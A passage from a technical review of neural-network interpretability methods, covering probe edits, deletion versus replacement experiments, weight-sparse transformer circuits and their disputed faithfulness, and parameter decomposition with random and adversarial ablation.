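|---|---|---|---|
| L0–L2 | 8.7–15.1 | 95–99% | 69–72% |
| L3–L4 | 23.7–24.8 | over 99% | 73–76% |
| L5–L7 | 19.2–22.1 | over 99% | 60–65% |

The probe directions keep changing until the middle of the network, and probes trained on the early layers fail on later ones. Yet editing the early directions changed the top prediction almost as often as editing the later ones. The 99% figure therefore cannot distinguish the proposed representation from whatever the early probes found. The early edits were not necessarily just disruptive, since those directions may carry partial information about the board.

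A change in the top prediction is also an easy test to pass. A board often has several forced moves, and the training data listed them in random order, so the network may give them similar probabilities. Slightly lowering the probability of one can then make another the top prediction.

Kniazev and Fijalkow report no edits of the same size along random directions, and no edits along the directions for a different digit or row. Their main evidence against general disruption is that 73% to 76% of the new predictions in L3 and L4 were legal on the original board. Most of the 729 possible placements are illegal on any given board, so the network had clearly kept much of its information. But the share of legal predictions was nearly as high in the early layers, so it is weak evidence about these particular directions. The larger fall in the score from L3 onward is better evidence, though without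 a random control it is hard to tell how much of it is specific to these directions.

The published results do not cover the hypothesis's more specific predictions. If the edit makes the network treat d as present in a row, the scores for placing d elsewhere in that row should also fall, while the scores for placing other digits there should not. Legality should also depend on the board after the move, since the edit is meant to insert that state.

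Two deletion experiments in the same study have better controls. Kniazev and Fijalkow mean-ablated three attention heads, each specialised in one part of the board. This raised the scores of illegal moves in that part by 0.9 to 1.7 and slightly lowered them in a comparable part. They also found 91 neurons in the last MLP that respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit. On 1,000 boards with two such cells, they ablated the neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill. The correct move's score fell by 11.4, while the score for the other cell's move rose by 0.7. General disruption would have lowered both scores. These experiments are good evidence that the heads and neurons do specific jobs, but they do not test the row, column and box directions.

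### Intermediate steps in arithmetic

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used replacement to work out which of several readable quantities a network passes on. Each prompt gives a number N, a base B and a position D, and the network has to output the digit at position D when N is written in base B. The rightmost position is 0. The formula is

answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 250, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 15.6, which rounds down to 15, so the answer is 15.

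The formula suggests a four-step algorithm: compute B^D, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from different seeds and tested them on combinations of N and B held out of training, where average accuracy was 99.83%. They then trained linear probes for every step and compared them with linear models that used only N, B and D as inputs. The scores are R², the share of the variation that a model explains.

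| Quantity | Where the probe worked best | R² of the probe | R² from N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | Position of D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D | Position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N / B^D⌋ | Position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | Output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The steps appear in roughly the right order, which makes the algorithm look plausible. But the probes could also decode the intermediate quantities from networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training. An untrained transformer still mixes its inputs in nonlinear ways, and a linear probe can combine the results into a good estimate of a quantity the network was never trained to compute.

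Darade and Thorat first tried deletion, blocking attention from the output positions to D. Blocking layer 0 had no effect, but blocking layers 0 and 1 lowered accuracy to 73%, and blocking all ten layers lowered it to 32%. Accuracy was 91% with layers 2 to 9 blocked, but only 35% with layers 1 to 9 blocked. The network therefore depends mainly on what the output positions read from D in the early layers. These tests don't show what that information is, because losing D, B^D or the quotient could cause the same mistakes.

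To find out, the researchers replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from D with those from a second prompt, called the donor, at every layer, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The values are the information that attention carries from a position. For each prompt, the researchers chose one donor with a different N, one with a different B and one with a different D, all with different answers from the original.

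The table shows what should happen in the example above, where the original answer is 15. The last column gives the networks' results on all the test prompts.

| Donor | Answer if the route carries D | If it carries B^D | If it carries ⌊N / B^D⌋ | Result in the networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 200 | 15 | 15 | 12 | Original answer in 100% of cases |
| B = 10 | 15 | 9 | 9 | Original answer in 100% of cases |
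| D = 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Donor's answer in 99.84% of cases |

Only D fits all three rows. B^D and the two versions of the quotient were readable at that position but failed the causal test, because changing N or B there had no effect on the answer. This experiment did not test the final answer, which was readable at the output, where the network has to produce it.

The prompt's order makes the result unusually complete. In the test prompts, N and B come before D, and only the output positions come after it. The network therefore cannot compute B^D or the quotient before it reaches D, and D's position can influence the answer only through the connections that Darade and Thorat changed. If the network relies on the quotient, it must compute the quotient at the output positions.

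A search for a smaller circuit supports this picture. The researchers kept about 20% of the attention connections they considered and retained 93.4% accuracy, and N, B and D reached the output positions mostly by separate routes. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three, and they acknowledge that this last stage may still follow the arithmetic formula. The evidence therefore supports "Represented is not computed" well for the position of D, but does not establish it for the whole network.

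### When deletion and replacement disagree

Deletion and replacement measure different quantities, so they can disagree even if both experiments are free of errors. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* derives the difference for a network whose components add their contributions to a score. If a component contributes a on the current input and a' on the source, then

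- deleting it changes the score by −a
- replacing it changes the score by a' − a.

Suppose a network outputs "plural" when a score is negative and "singular" when it is positive. The score is the sum of two components, each contributing −1 on a plural input and +2 on a singular one. Deleting either component on the plural input changes the score from −2 to −1, so the output is still "plural". Replacing either with its value from the singular input changes the score to +1, so the output switches to "singular". A researcher might conclude from deletion alone that neither component matters, or from replacement alone that each controls the output by itself.

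Conversely, replacing a component that contributes the same amount on both inputs changes nothing, even if deleting it destroys the behaviour. The arithmetic networks, for example, needed the signal from D's position, but the useful content of that signal did not depend on the donor's N or B.

| Deletion | Replacement | What the outcome suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The answer gets worse | The answer becomes the one that is right for the source | The network uses this part, and the part carries the proposed concept |
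| No effect | The answer becomes the one that is right for the source | Other parts carry the same information, or the replacement has activated an unusual pathway |
| The answer gets worse | No effect | The network needs this part, but for something that does not differ between the two inputs |
| The answer gets worse | The answer changes to a different wrong one | The part carries another variable, or the edit has disrupted the network |
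| No effect | No effect | The network does not use the concept here, or the experiment has missed where it is |

An unusual pathway is the hardest of these to detect because it can produce exactly the answer the researcher predicted. Suppose a neuron responds only when two signals are both high, which never happens on real inputs. A replacement that raises one signal while the other is already high will activate the neuron, which may then push the output towards the predicted answer. Grant and colleagues built networks in which hidden pathways produced this kind of misleading confirmation. They also tested three common methods, including interchange interventions on a language model, and found that the edited activations differed measurably from natural ones.

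They do not conclude that such results are wrong, since a difference between edited and natural activations is harmless if later layers do not respond to it. They also trained the method that finds a concept's directions to keep edited activations closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the difference without lowering the accuracy of the swaps, which suggests that those swaps did not need unnatural activations to succeed.

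Geiger and colleagues give a related reason to be cautious about steering, which adds a chosen vector to a network's activations to control its output. The activations may have the same value along that vector's direction on every real input. An interchange intervention along that direction would then change nothing, because the source and the base always match there. Steering can therefore control a network along a direction that it never uses to tell one input from another.

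When neither deletion nor replacement has an effect, the researcher should first check whether they edited the wrong directions or the wrong layer. In the pretrained models Jiang tested, the layer where a probe read a concept best was never the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. In the bracket networks, deleting depth had no effect on the choice of closing bracket. A replacement test could insert the maximum depth into the network's representation of a shallow string. If the network uses depth at that point, this should stop it from opening another bracket.

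## Closing strings in a weight-sparse code model, and a replication that disputes the method

Much of the difficulty in the experiments so far comes from locating the concept. An ordinary network can spread one concept over many neurons and use the same neuron for several concepts, so a researcher who removes a direction may miss part of the concept or damage another. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid this problem by training transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. They hoped that each concept would then occupy only a few neurons or channels, which they could ablate directly.

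### Training with most weights at zero

The residual stream in most of these models is 2,048 numbers wide, and Gao and colleagues call each number a channel. In a dense model, where nearly all weights are non-zero, every neuron reads from and writes to every channel, so a concept can be spread across all of them without adding connections. A neuron with only a few connections cannot read a concept spread that widely.

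After each training step, the researchers keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. The share they keep falls steadily from 100% to its final value over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero at the end. The optimiser still computes an update for every weight, so a zeroed weight can become non-zero again if its update is large enough. They also limit the activations, usually keeping only the largest quarter of the values at each stage.

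One part of the model stays dense, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the latest token, so the sparse weights do not have to store which tokens commonly follow which. Training a weight-sparse model takes far more computation than training a dense one of the same ability, as a later section discusses.

### Pruning to a target loss

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, it closes a string with a single or double quote, and in another, it closes a list with one bracket or two.

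They searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The nodes in these circuits are much smaller than the attention heads in the GPT-2 circuits described earlier. A node is one neuron, one channel of a head's query, key or value vector, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a single non-zero weight between two nodes.

The search is the mask learning described earlier, applied to nodes instead of edges. Every mask is exactly 0 or 1, and a node with a mask of 0 is fixed at its average activation over the training data. Gradient descent doesn't work through such an abrupt switch, so the researchers substitute the slope of a smooth curve. The same nodes stay in the circuit on every prompt and at every position. The researchers adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. A circuit that always gave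 the right answer a probability of 86% would have that loss.

Averaging over all the training data makes this a harder test than averaging over the task's own prompts. An average over those prompts would preserve every signal they share, so the circuit would have to supply less of the computation itself.

Other parts of the procedure make the test easier. After pruning, the researchers scale and shift the circuit's final scores by fitted constants, because pruned models tend to be badly calibrated. They write that it is "unclear whether this is principled". They also tune the search settings separately for each model and task, over 256 pruning runs, so each reported circuit is the best of many attempts.

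### From the opening quote to the closing quote

The string task uses prompts in which an opening parenthesis and a quote mark form a single token, either `("` or `('`. The model must later output the matching `")` or `')`. The circuit Gao and colleagues found does this in two steps, with 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In the first step, two neurons in the first MLP read the opening token. One, a quote detector, is positive for both kinds of quote. The other, a quote-type classifier, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Both write to the residual stream at the position of the opening quote.

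The second step happens in layer 10, where one attention head uses the detector's signal as its key and the classifier's signal as its value. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant q, so the attention score for position k is

q × (quote detector at k).

The opening quote gets the highest score, and the softmax gives it most of the attention. The head therefore copies the classifier's signal from the opening quote to the last position. A positive signal raises the score of `")`, and a negative one raises the score of `')`.

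The query has no information about which quote to use, but the head still needs it, because a query of zero would make every attention score zero. The researchers confirmed this on ordinary Python code. Setting the query to zero raised the model's loss by 0.000147 per token, while fixing it at a constant raised it by only 0.000026. This matches the pattern described in the section on ablation methods for a component that supplies a necessary constant.

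Sparse weights also make it practical to check what else the circuit's parts do. The two neurons, the query–key channel and the value channel have 41 edges in total, and the string circuit uses 9 of them. A single neuron in a dense model of the same width would have thousands. The channel that the head writes to also has a clear meaning in ordinary code, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked this example because it is unusually clean.

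### Keeping only the circuit and deleting only the circuit

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits for sufficiency and necessity. A circuit could still do its task after they mean-ablated everything outside it. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely impaired performance.

The search optimises for reaching the target loss, so any circuit from a successful search will pass the sufficiency test. The necessity test is more independent of the search, which never measures the effect of removing the circuit. The necessity test shows that the full model depends on these nodes, but not that they serve the same function in the full model as in the pruned one.

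OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the test slightly differently from the paper. According to the summary, deleting the few edges of the string circuit makes the model fail. The paper describes deleting nodes, which also cuts all their connections outside the circuit.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, ran a more selective necessity test on weight-sparse models with 416 million parameters in total, trained to choose the next step in short logical proofs. Some proofs require a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, while others combine two or more. The circuits for combined proofs included components absent from the circuits for the corresponding single rules. Ablating these extra components in a sparse model reduced accuracy on combined proofs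 but left accuracy on single-rule proofs largely intact. This difference makes general damage a less likely explanation, although combined proofs may simply be easier to disrupt.

In their sufficiency test, Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well, and pruned both to the same loss on each task. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average, which is the paper's best-known result.

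Size here is the number of edges, or non-zero weights. This measure favours sparse models because a given set of nodes has more edges between them in a dense model, where almost every possible connection exists. Some of the 16-fold difference therefore follows from how the two models were built. The difference still matters to someone tracing the connections by hand, but it does not mean that the dense model needs 16 times as many neurons.

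### Predicting failures on long lists

A better way to test a circuit is to use it to predict something new about the full model. Gao and colleagues did this successfully with the bracket-counting task, where the model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`.

The circuit begins with a value channel that is active at every opening bracket. It belongs to a head in layer 2 whose queries are close to zero, so the head attends equally to every token and outputs an average:

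list depth signal ≈ (number of opening brackets) / (number of tokens so far).

A head in layer 4 uses this depth signal as its query. The head has an attention sink, a learned constant that absorbs the attention unless some attention score is high enough to compete. The sink acts as a threshold, so the head attends to the text and raises the score of `]]` when the depth signal is strong, and otherwise contributes almost nothing.

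Because the signal is an average, it depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of opening brackets. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give a signal of 0.10, and one gives 0.05, so a threshold between the two separates nested from flat lists. But a nested list with two opening brackets among 100 tokens gives a signal of only 0.02, so the model should misclassify it as flat. The model should also misclassify a flat list as nested if a code comment before it contains extra unclosed opening brackets.

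Both predictions held in the full, unpruned model. It closed long nested lists with a single bracket, and its errors followed the strength of the depth signal. A comment with stray brackets made it close a flat list with two brackets. This is the paper's best evidence that a pruned circuit reflects what the full model does, because the search had not used these inputs and many other ways of counting brackets would not fail this way.

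The long-list failure also occurred in dense models of similar ability, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that the weakness is not limited to sparse models. Dense models could also be averaging brackets, or they could fail on long lists for another reason. The stray-bracket test is more specific because it pushes the model towards the deeper answer instead of just making the task harder.

The bracket circuit is more complicated than its diagram of 7 nodes and 4 edges. The researchers removed some components by hand, including attention in layer 3 that amplifies the depth signal, and rescaled the remaining nodes to compensate. To test whether the layer-3 signal was redundant, they replaced it with a multiple of the layer-2 signal. This raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 per token, while deleting the signal raised it by 0.004, so most of the layer-3 signal's contribution was a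 scaled copy of the layer-2 signal. The six channels in the simplified circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out have another 1,217.

The researchers examined only three circuits this closely, choosing them because they looked simple. The third tracks whether a variable named "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to find that place and copy the type from there. Gao and colleagues describe even this computation as only partly interpretable.

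### A replication on short stories

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on English stories written in simple language. He trained two-layer models, three sparse and one dense, and pruned them on three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she", as in "when leo ran to the beach, he"
- choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him"
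- choosing a full stop or a question mark.

Drori mostly replicated the main result. On both pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two did, and by a smaller margin. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so the sparse models' advantage does not come only from how Gao and colleagues measured circuit size.

He then asked whether the circuits were faithful, meaning whether they worked as the full model does, and found four problems.

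Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". No story continues like this, so the model had no reason to learn the rule. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of the answers right. The real pronoun task took about 10 nodes.

There are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,024, so the search has many chances to find a route that the full network never uses. The nonsense circuit uses a real ability of the network to distinguish male names from female ones, along with existing ways to raise the scores of "is" and "when". Pruning connects these parts by deleting whatever normally keeps them apart. The threefold difference in size suggests that the real circuit is more than an accident of the search, but a small circuit with a low loss is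 not enough to show that the model performs a computation.

In the full model, one head in the second layer attends strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned pronoun circuit keeps that head's value channels but none of its queries or keys, so the head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because those value channels respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so their average over the sentence contains little except the name's gender. A researcher who saw only the circuit would miss that the full model attends strongly to the name.

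Some nodes behave differently in the pruned circuits than in the full model. One node in a him-or-her circuit is negative for female names, but in the full model it is positive for male names. Another tracks the gender of the first name at the end of the sentence, which it does not do in the full model. In a punctuation circuit, one node separates questions from statements only after pruning.

This can happen because a node's activation depends on its inputs, and pruning changes them. Suppose a node adds two signals, one that is +1 for female names and another that is −1 for female names. In the full model they cancel, and the node carries no information about gender. If the search deletes one of them, the node becomes a perfect gender detector.

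**Failure on new prompts.** When Drori pruned the model on the him-or-her task, the two names in every prompt had opposite genders. A model could therefore choose the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On such prompts, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, compared with 89% on the original prompts, so it mainly matches the first name.

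Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts. A circuit that had only lost some information would give a probability near 50%, so these circuits followed the wrong rule. The runs differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data, but they produced circuits that followed two different rules. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term circuit non-uniqueness for cases like this, in which different circuits match the full model on the same task.

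The full model may also follow the wrong rule slightly. Its lower probability on same-gender prompts would make sense if the second name had a small influence on the answer. Pruning would then have turned a minor tendency into the whole explanation.

### How layer normalisation can inflate a weak signal

Drori also found a reason why the circuits may be so small. Before the model computes its final scores, layer normalisation rescales the residual stream. In the simplest version, which Gao and colleagues use, it divides the stream h by its typical size:

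h / r, where r = √(average of the squared channels).

Pruning removes most of what the layers add to the stream, so r falls, and dividing by a smaller r makes the remaining signal larger. Suppose 20 nodes in the full model each add 1 to the direction that favours the correct word, and r is 10. The signal after normalisation is 20/10 = 2. If pruning keeps only two of these nodes and r falls to 1, the signal is still 2/1 = 2. The circuit then appears to produce the full signal with a tenth of the nodes. If r had stayed at 10, the circuit's signal would be 0.2.

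This effect also occurs in models that aren't sparse. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains that ablating any component shrinks the stream and so amplifies the other components, which can make the ablated one look less important than it is. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), zero ablation changed the size of the stream more than other kinds of ablation did, although for some heads every kind had a similar effect. Removing one head from the last layer of a small language model could shrink the stream by around 5%. Pruning removes almost everything, so the effect should be much larger.

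Drori confirmed that the final stream was smaller in the pruned models. He then froze the normalisation by running the full model on each batch of prompts, saving the values of r, and using them in the pruned model. The circuits then needed many more nodes to reach the same loss, as expected if rescaling had been helping them.

Freezing did not reliably make the circuits faithful. More of the him-or-her circuits handled same-gender prompts correctly in the sparse model with 3,072 channels, but fewer did in the one with 1,024. Drori found this surprising and suggests that luck may be involved, since he tuned the search once for each model and task and used those settings in all 100 runs. A simpler explanation is that freezing r stops a circuit from amplifying a weak signal, but nothing in the training prompts steers the search toward either of the two rules.

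In a dense model, freezing the normalisation scale can clarify an ablation result without changing its main conclusion. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined heads in GPT-2 small that contribute more when other heads are removed. These backup heads kept 81% of their increase with the scale frozen, so rescaling accounts for only a small part of it.

A network without layer normalisation would avoid the problem. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) replaced layer normalisation with a fixed linear step in every size of GPT-2, with little loss of performance. But the constant that Gao and colleagues fit to a circuit's final scores could cause a similar problem. Multiplying all the scores by 10 would bring a signal that had shrunk to 0.2 back up to 2, with or without layer normalisation.

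### How much depends on zero ablation

Drori replaced the removed activations with zero, an important difference from the original experiments, in which Gao and colleagues used averages. He did so because zero usually gave smaller circuits. He later wrote that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though these would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". A commenter on his post reported that mean ablation generally gave smaller circuits in their own experiments, so the two setups may differ in some other respect too. Drori also trained his sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps between them called bridges, but he expects this made little difference.

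Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, provide some evidence on the choice of substitute, although they studied dense models. They took published circuits for four tasks and made many altered versions of the same size. They then compared the versions in pairs and measured how often the circuit with the better score on the usual faithfulness measure was worse at reproducing the full model's behaviour on new prompts.

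| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Choosing a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Zero ablation was the least reliable on three of the four tasks, which supports the objection to Drori's method. But mean ablation was also wrong in up to a quarter of the pairs, and it was the worst choice for the task with two names. Resampling had low error rates partly because Geng and colleagues also used it to decide which circuit was really better.

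They attribute many of these errors to changes in the circuit's inputs from the rest of the network. In 100 cases where the score persistently ranked the wrong circuit higher, they restored some of the full model's signals, and the ranking reversed in 96. Drori's nodes with new roles are a more visible example of the same problem.

Two of Drori's four findings would probably remain with mean ablation. Replacing all of a head's queries and keys with their averages gives every position the same attention score, so the head attends equally to every word, as it does with zeros. Prompts whose names always have opposite genders fit both pronoun rules, whatever values replace the ablated ones. The effects of mean ablation on the nonsense task and the nodes with new roles are harder to predict.

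Gao and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They write that mean ablation is "not a perfect measure of faithfulness" and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test with two conditions. Activations that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable, and a node outside the circuit must be replaceable with any value it takes on real data. Their circuits meet the first condition only on some tasks, and the researchers found the second much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test.

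They defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That is plausible for an ablation chosen at random, but a search selects for the rare combinations that help, and Drori's nonsense circuit shows that it can find them, at least with zero ablation. Their stronger argument is that both prompts in a pair in the variable task use the same variable name, so replacing signals with those from the paired prompt would miss the head that copies the name, while mean ablation detects it.

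A circuit can also succeed with the wrong rule more easily on some tasks than on others. In the string task, the two prompts in a pair differ only in the opening quote, so any circuit that succeeds must get its answer from that token. Drori's task involves two names, so the search has more than one clue to choose from. The bracket circuit has the strongest support, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict mistakes in the full model. The 17 circuits that they did not examine by hand have no such support, and Drori's results give good reason to doubt that all of them are faithful.

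### Sparse training without the pruning

Drori says his results are evidence against the pruning algorithm and leave open whether sparse training is useful. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested sparse training without searching for a circuit. They set one MLP weight at a time to zero in models from both studies and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

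To test a rule, they deleted the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and then deleted it only where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance in the first case and at most 25% in the second. It also had to apply to no more than half of all positions, since a rule that always applies would pass trivially. The table shows the share of non-zero weights with a rule that reliably passed on new text.

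| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most useful, because they have the same architecture and learned from the same stories. It suggests that sparse training makes individual weights easier to understand. The result does not depend on a favourable combination of nodes, since the rest of the network stays intact in each test. The result is modest, because most of the non-zero weights had no reliable rule, and a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. The rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so some of the other weights may have a clear purpose that the rules cannot describe.

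The dispute affects the 16-fold figure more directly, because Gao and colleagues measured it with the disputed pruning method. The ratio would still hold if rescaling and accidental routes shrank the circuits in sparse and dense models by the same factor, but they may not. Drori proposes changing the algorithm to favour faithful circuits and then repeating the comparison.

Faithfulness is difficult to measure. Drori ranked nodes by the damage from removing each one and checked whether the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit he examined scored poorly, but he was not convinced that the circuits were unfaithful, because many of the missing nodes seemed only to keep the network's activations in their normal range. The next section describes another proposal, which lets an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate so that a circuit cannot depend on one convenient set of deletions.

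## Removing connections read directly from the weights

In parameter decomposition, researchers test a proposed sub-network against many sets of deletions, so they are less likely to find a spurious circuit like the one in Drori's nonsense task. They also look for the sub-network's parts in the weights instead of among neurons, channels or attention heads.

### Splitting a weight matrix into subcomponents

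A weight matrix turns one vector into another. The simplest kind, a rank-one matrix, consists of a read direction v and a write direction u. Given an input h, it outputs (v · h)u, so it measures h along one direction and writes the result along another. Parameter decomposition approximates each weight matrix W of a trained network by a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ.

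Here Δ is the part of W that the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small. The sum can have more terms than W has rows or columns, because a network can store more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. In an attention layer, one subcomponent can span several heads.

Countless different sums add up to the same W. To choose among them, researchers look for a sum in which only a few subcomponents matter on any one input. A separate network estimates an importance g, between 0 and 1, for every subcomponent at every token position. An importance of 0 means that removing the subcomponent there should not affect the output, and an importance of 1 means that it has to stay. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importances together to minimise

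(change in the output after removing unimportant subcomponents) + λ × (total importance).

This resembles mask learning, except that the parts are learned along with the masks, and each input gets its own set of parts instead of one circuit for a whole task.

### Why one fixed removal can mislead

Computing the first term by multiplying every subcomponent by its importance removes all the unimportant ones at once, which can hide subcomponents whose effects cancel. Suppose subcomponent A adds 3 to the score for "her" and subcomponent B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so training can give both an importance of 0, even though removing either one alone would shift the score by 3.

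*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which each training input has its own invented component. That component produces the right output on its input, and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Removing the unimportant components on any training input therefore leaves only the one that gives the right answer. Together, the components are a lookup table of the training data, which someone could build without examining the network.

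Stochastic ablation avoids both problems by multiplying each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays whole, while one with an importance of 0 may keep any fraction of its strength. If A keeps 90% of its strength and B keeps 20%, the score shifts by 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1, so training has to give them higher importance. In the lookup table, components meant for other inputs become partly active and make the output wrong.

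Random removal can still miss errors that many small parts produce together. Suppose 100 subcomponents each contribute 0.1 to a score, half of them upwards and half downwards. Random removal typically shifts the score by about 0.3, because the contributions largely cancel. Removing only the negative ones, and all of them, shifts it by 5, but random draws will almost never select that combination. Adversarial ablation uses gradient ascent to search for the removals that change the output most. The search is allowed to alter only what the decomposition has labelled unimportant.

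### Random removal in two small transformers

Christensen and Riggs Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied stochastic ablation to a toy network whose solution they knew, before the adversarial version existed. Each input was a string of random tokens with a special token s somewhere in the middle and again at the end, and the network had to output the token that followed the first s. The network had two layers with one attention head each and no MLPs, so it needed two steps. In the first layer, the token after s attends to s, which marks that token as the one to copy. In the second, the final s attends to the marked token and copies it.

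The decomposition recovered these steps with 16 subcomponents. The query and key matrices in both layers and the first layer's value matrix needed one each. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, probably because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128. With only the important subcomponents in place, the output was almost identical to the original network's.

The match inside the network was less close. Attention in the second layer was nearly the same as in the original, with a KL divergence of 0.002, but in the first layer the divergence was 0.385. Some of this divergence may come from positions that have no effect on the answer, since the researchers scored only the last token.

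They then decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Only 96 subcomponents were active. In the first layer's MLP, two were specific to Bryant's name and one to "Woods". Removing one name's directions from the original weights sharply lowered the probability of that athlete's sport and left the other sentence largely unaffected. The edited model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete.

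Christensen and Riggs Smith suggest they may have found where the network stores these facts. But the "Woods" subcomponent could instead help identify the person, and removing it would then lower the probability of "golf" too. Checking other facts about Woods, such as his nationality, would help distinguish the two explanations. Two sentences also leave most of the network's weights unused, and the decomposition can build new computations from those weights. To discourage this, the researchers replaced only some of the layers at a time during training, so the replacements had to work with the original layers.

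### Adversarial removal in a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues added adversarial ablation in May 2026 and called the method VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition). They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on general text. They obtained 9,972 regularly used subcomponents from the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. On average, 205 of these were important at any one token. Doubling or quadrupling the number of available subcomponents did not increase the number used, which is evidence that the method was not building a lookup table.

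Bushnaq and colleagues report that keeping only the important subcomponents raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. With random removal, the loss was 2.84, equivalent to 27% of training. They also report results from longer searches for harmful removals.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the intact model |
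|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 1.4 |
| 80 | 3.8 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. After 320 steps of search, removing only supposedly unimportant parts produced 60% as much divergence. The decomposition fails badly under a search this long, though it withstands a short one.

### Six subcomponents or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the subcomponents behind single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction. The search with fixed removal kept 6 subcomponents, and the search with random and adversarial removal kept 150. The table shows the probability of "her" for each set under all three tests.

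| Treatment of the other subcomponents | 6 kept | 150 kept |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random amounts removed | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removals chosen adversarially | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the small set's six subcomponents carry the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and the other two respond to "lost" and favour a pronoun. The set also works for "The lady lost". But it gives "her" a much higher probability than the intact model does, which suggests that the deleted parts include competing predictions and that the set is an incomplete explanation. In this case, adversarial removal exposed a problem that random removal missed.

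The six subcomponents closely match the strongest pathways in the larger set, and removing one of them from the intact model changes its top prediction to "his", so they are not an accident of the search. They are enough to produce the word, but they leave out whatever suppresses the alternatives. Even the set of 150 is incomplete, since adversarial removal still lowers the probability from 0.586 to 0.443.

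### Closing an angle bracket

We can check fixed removal against the intact model in a second case. Given "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The adversarial search kept 158 subcomponents for this prediction.

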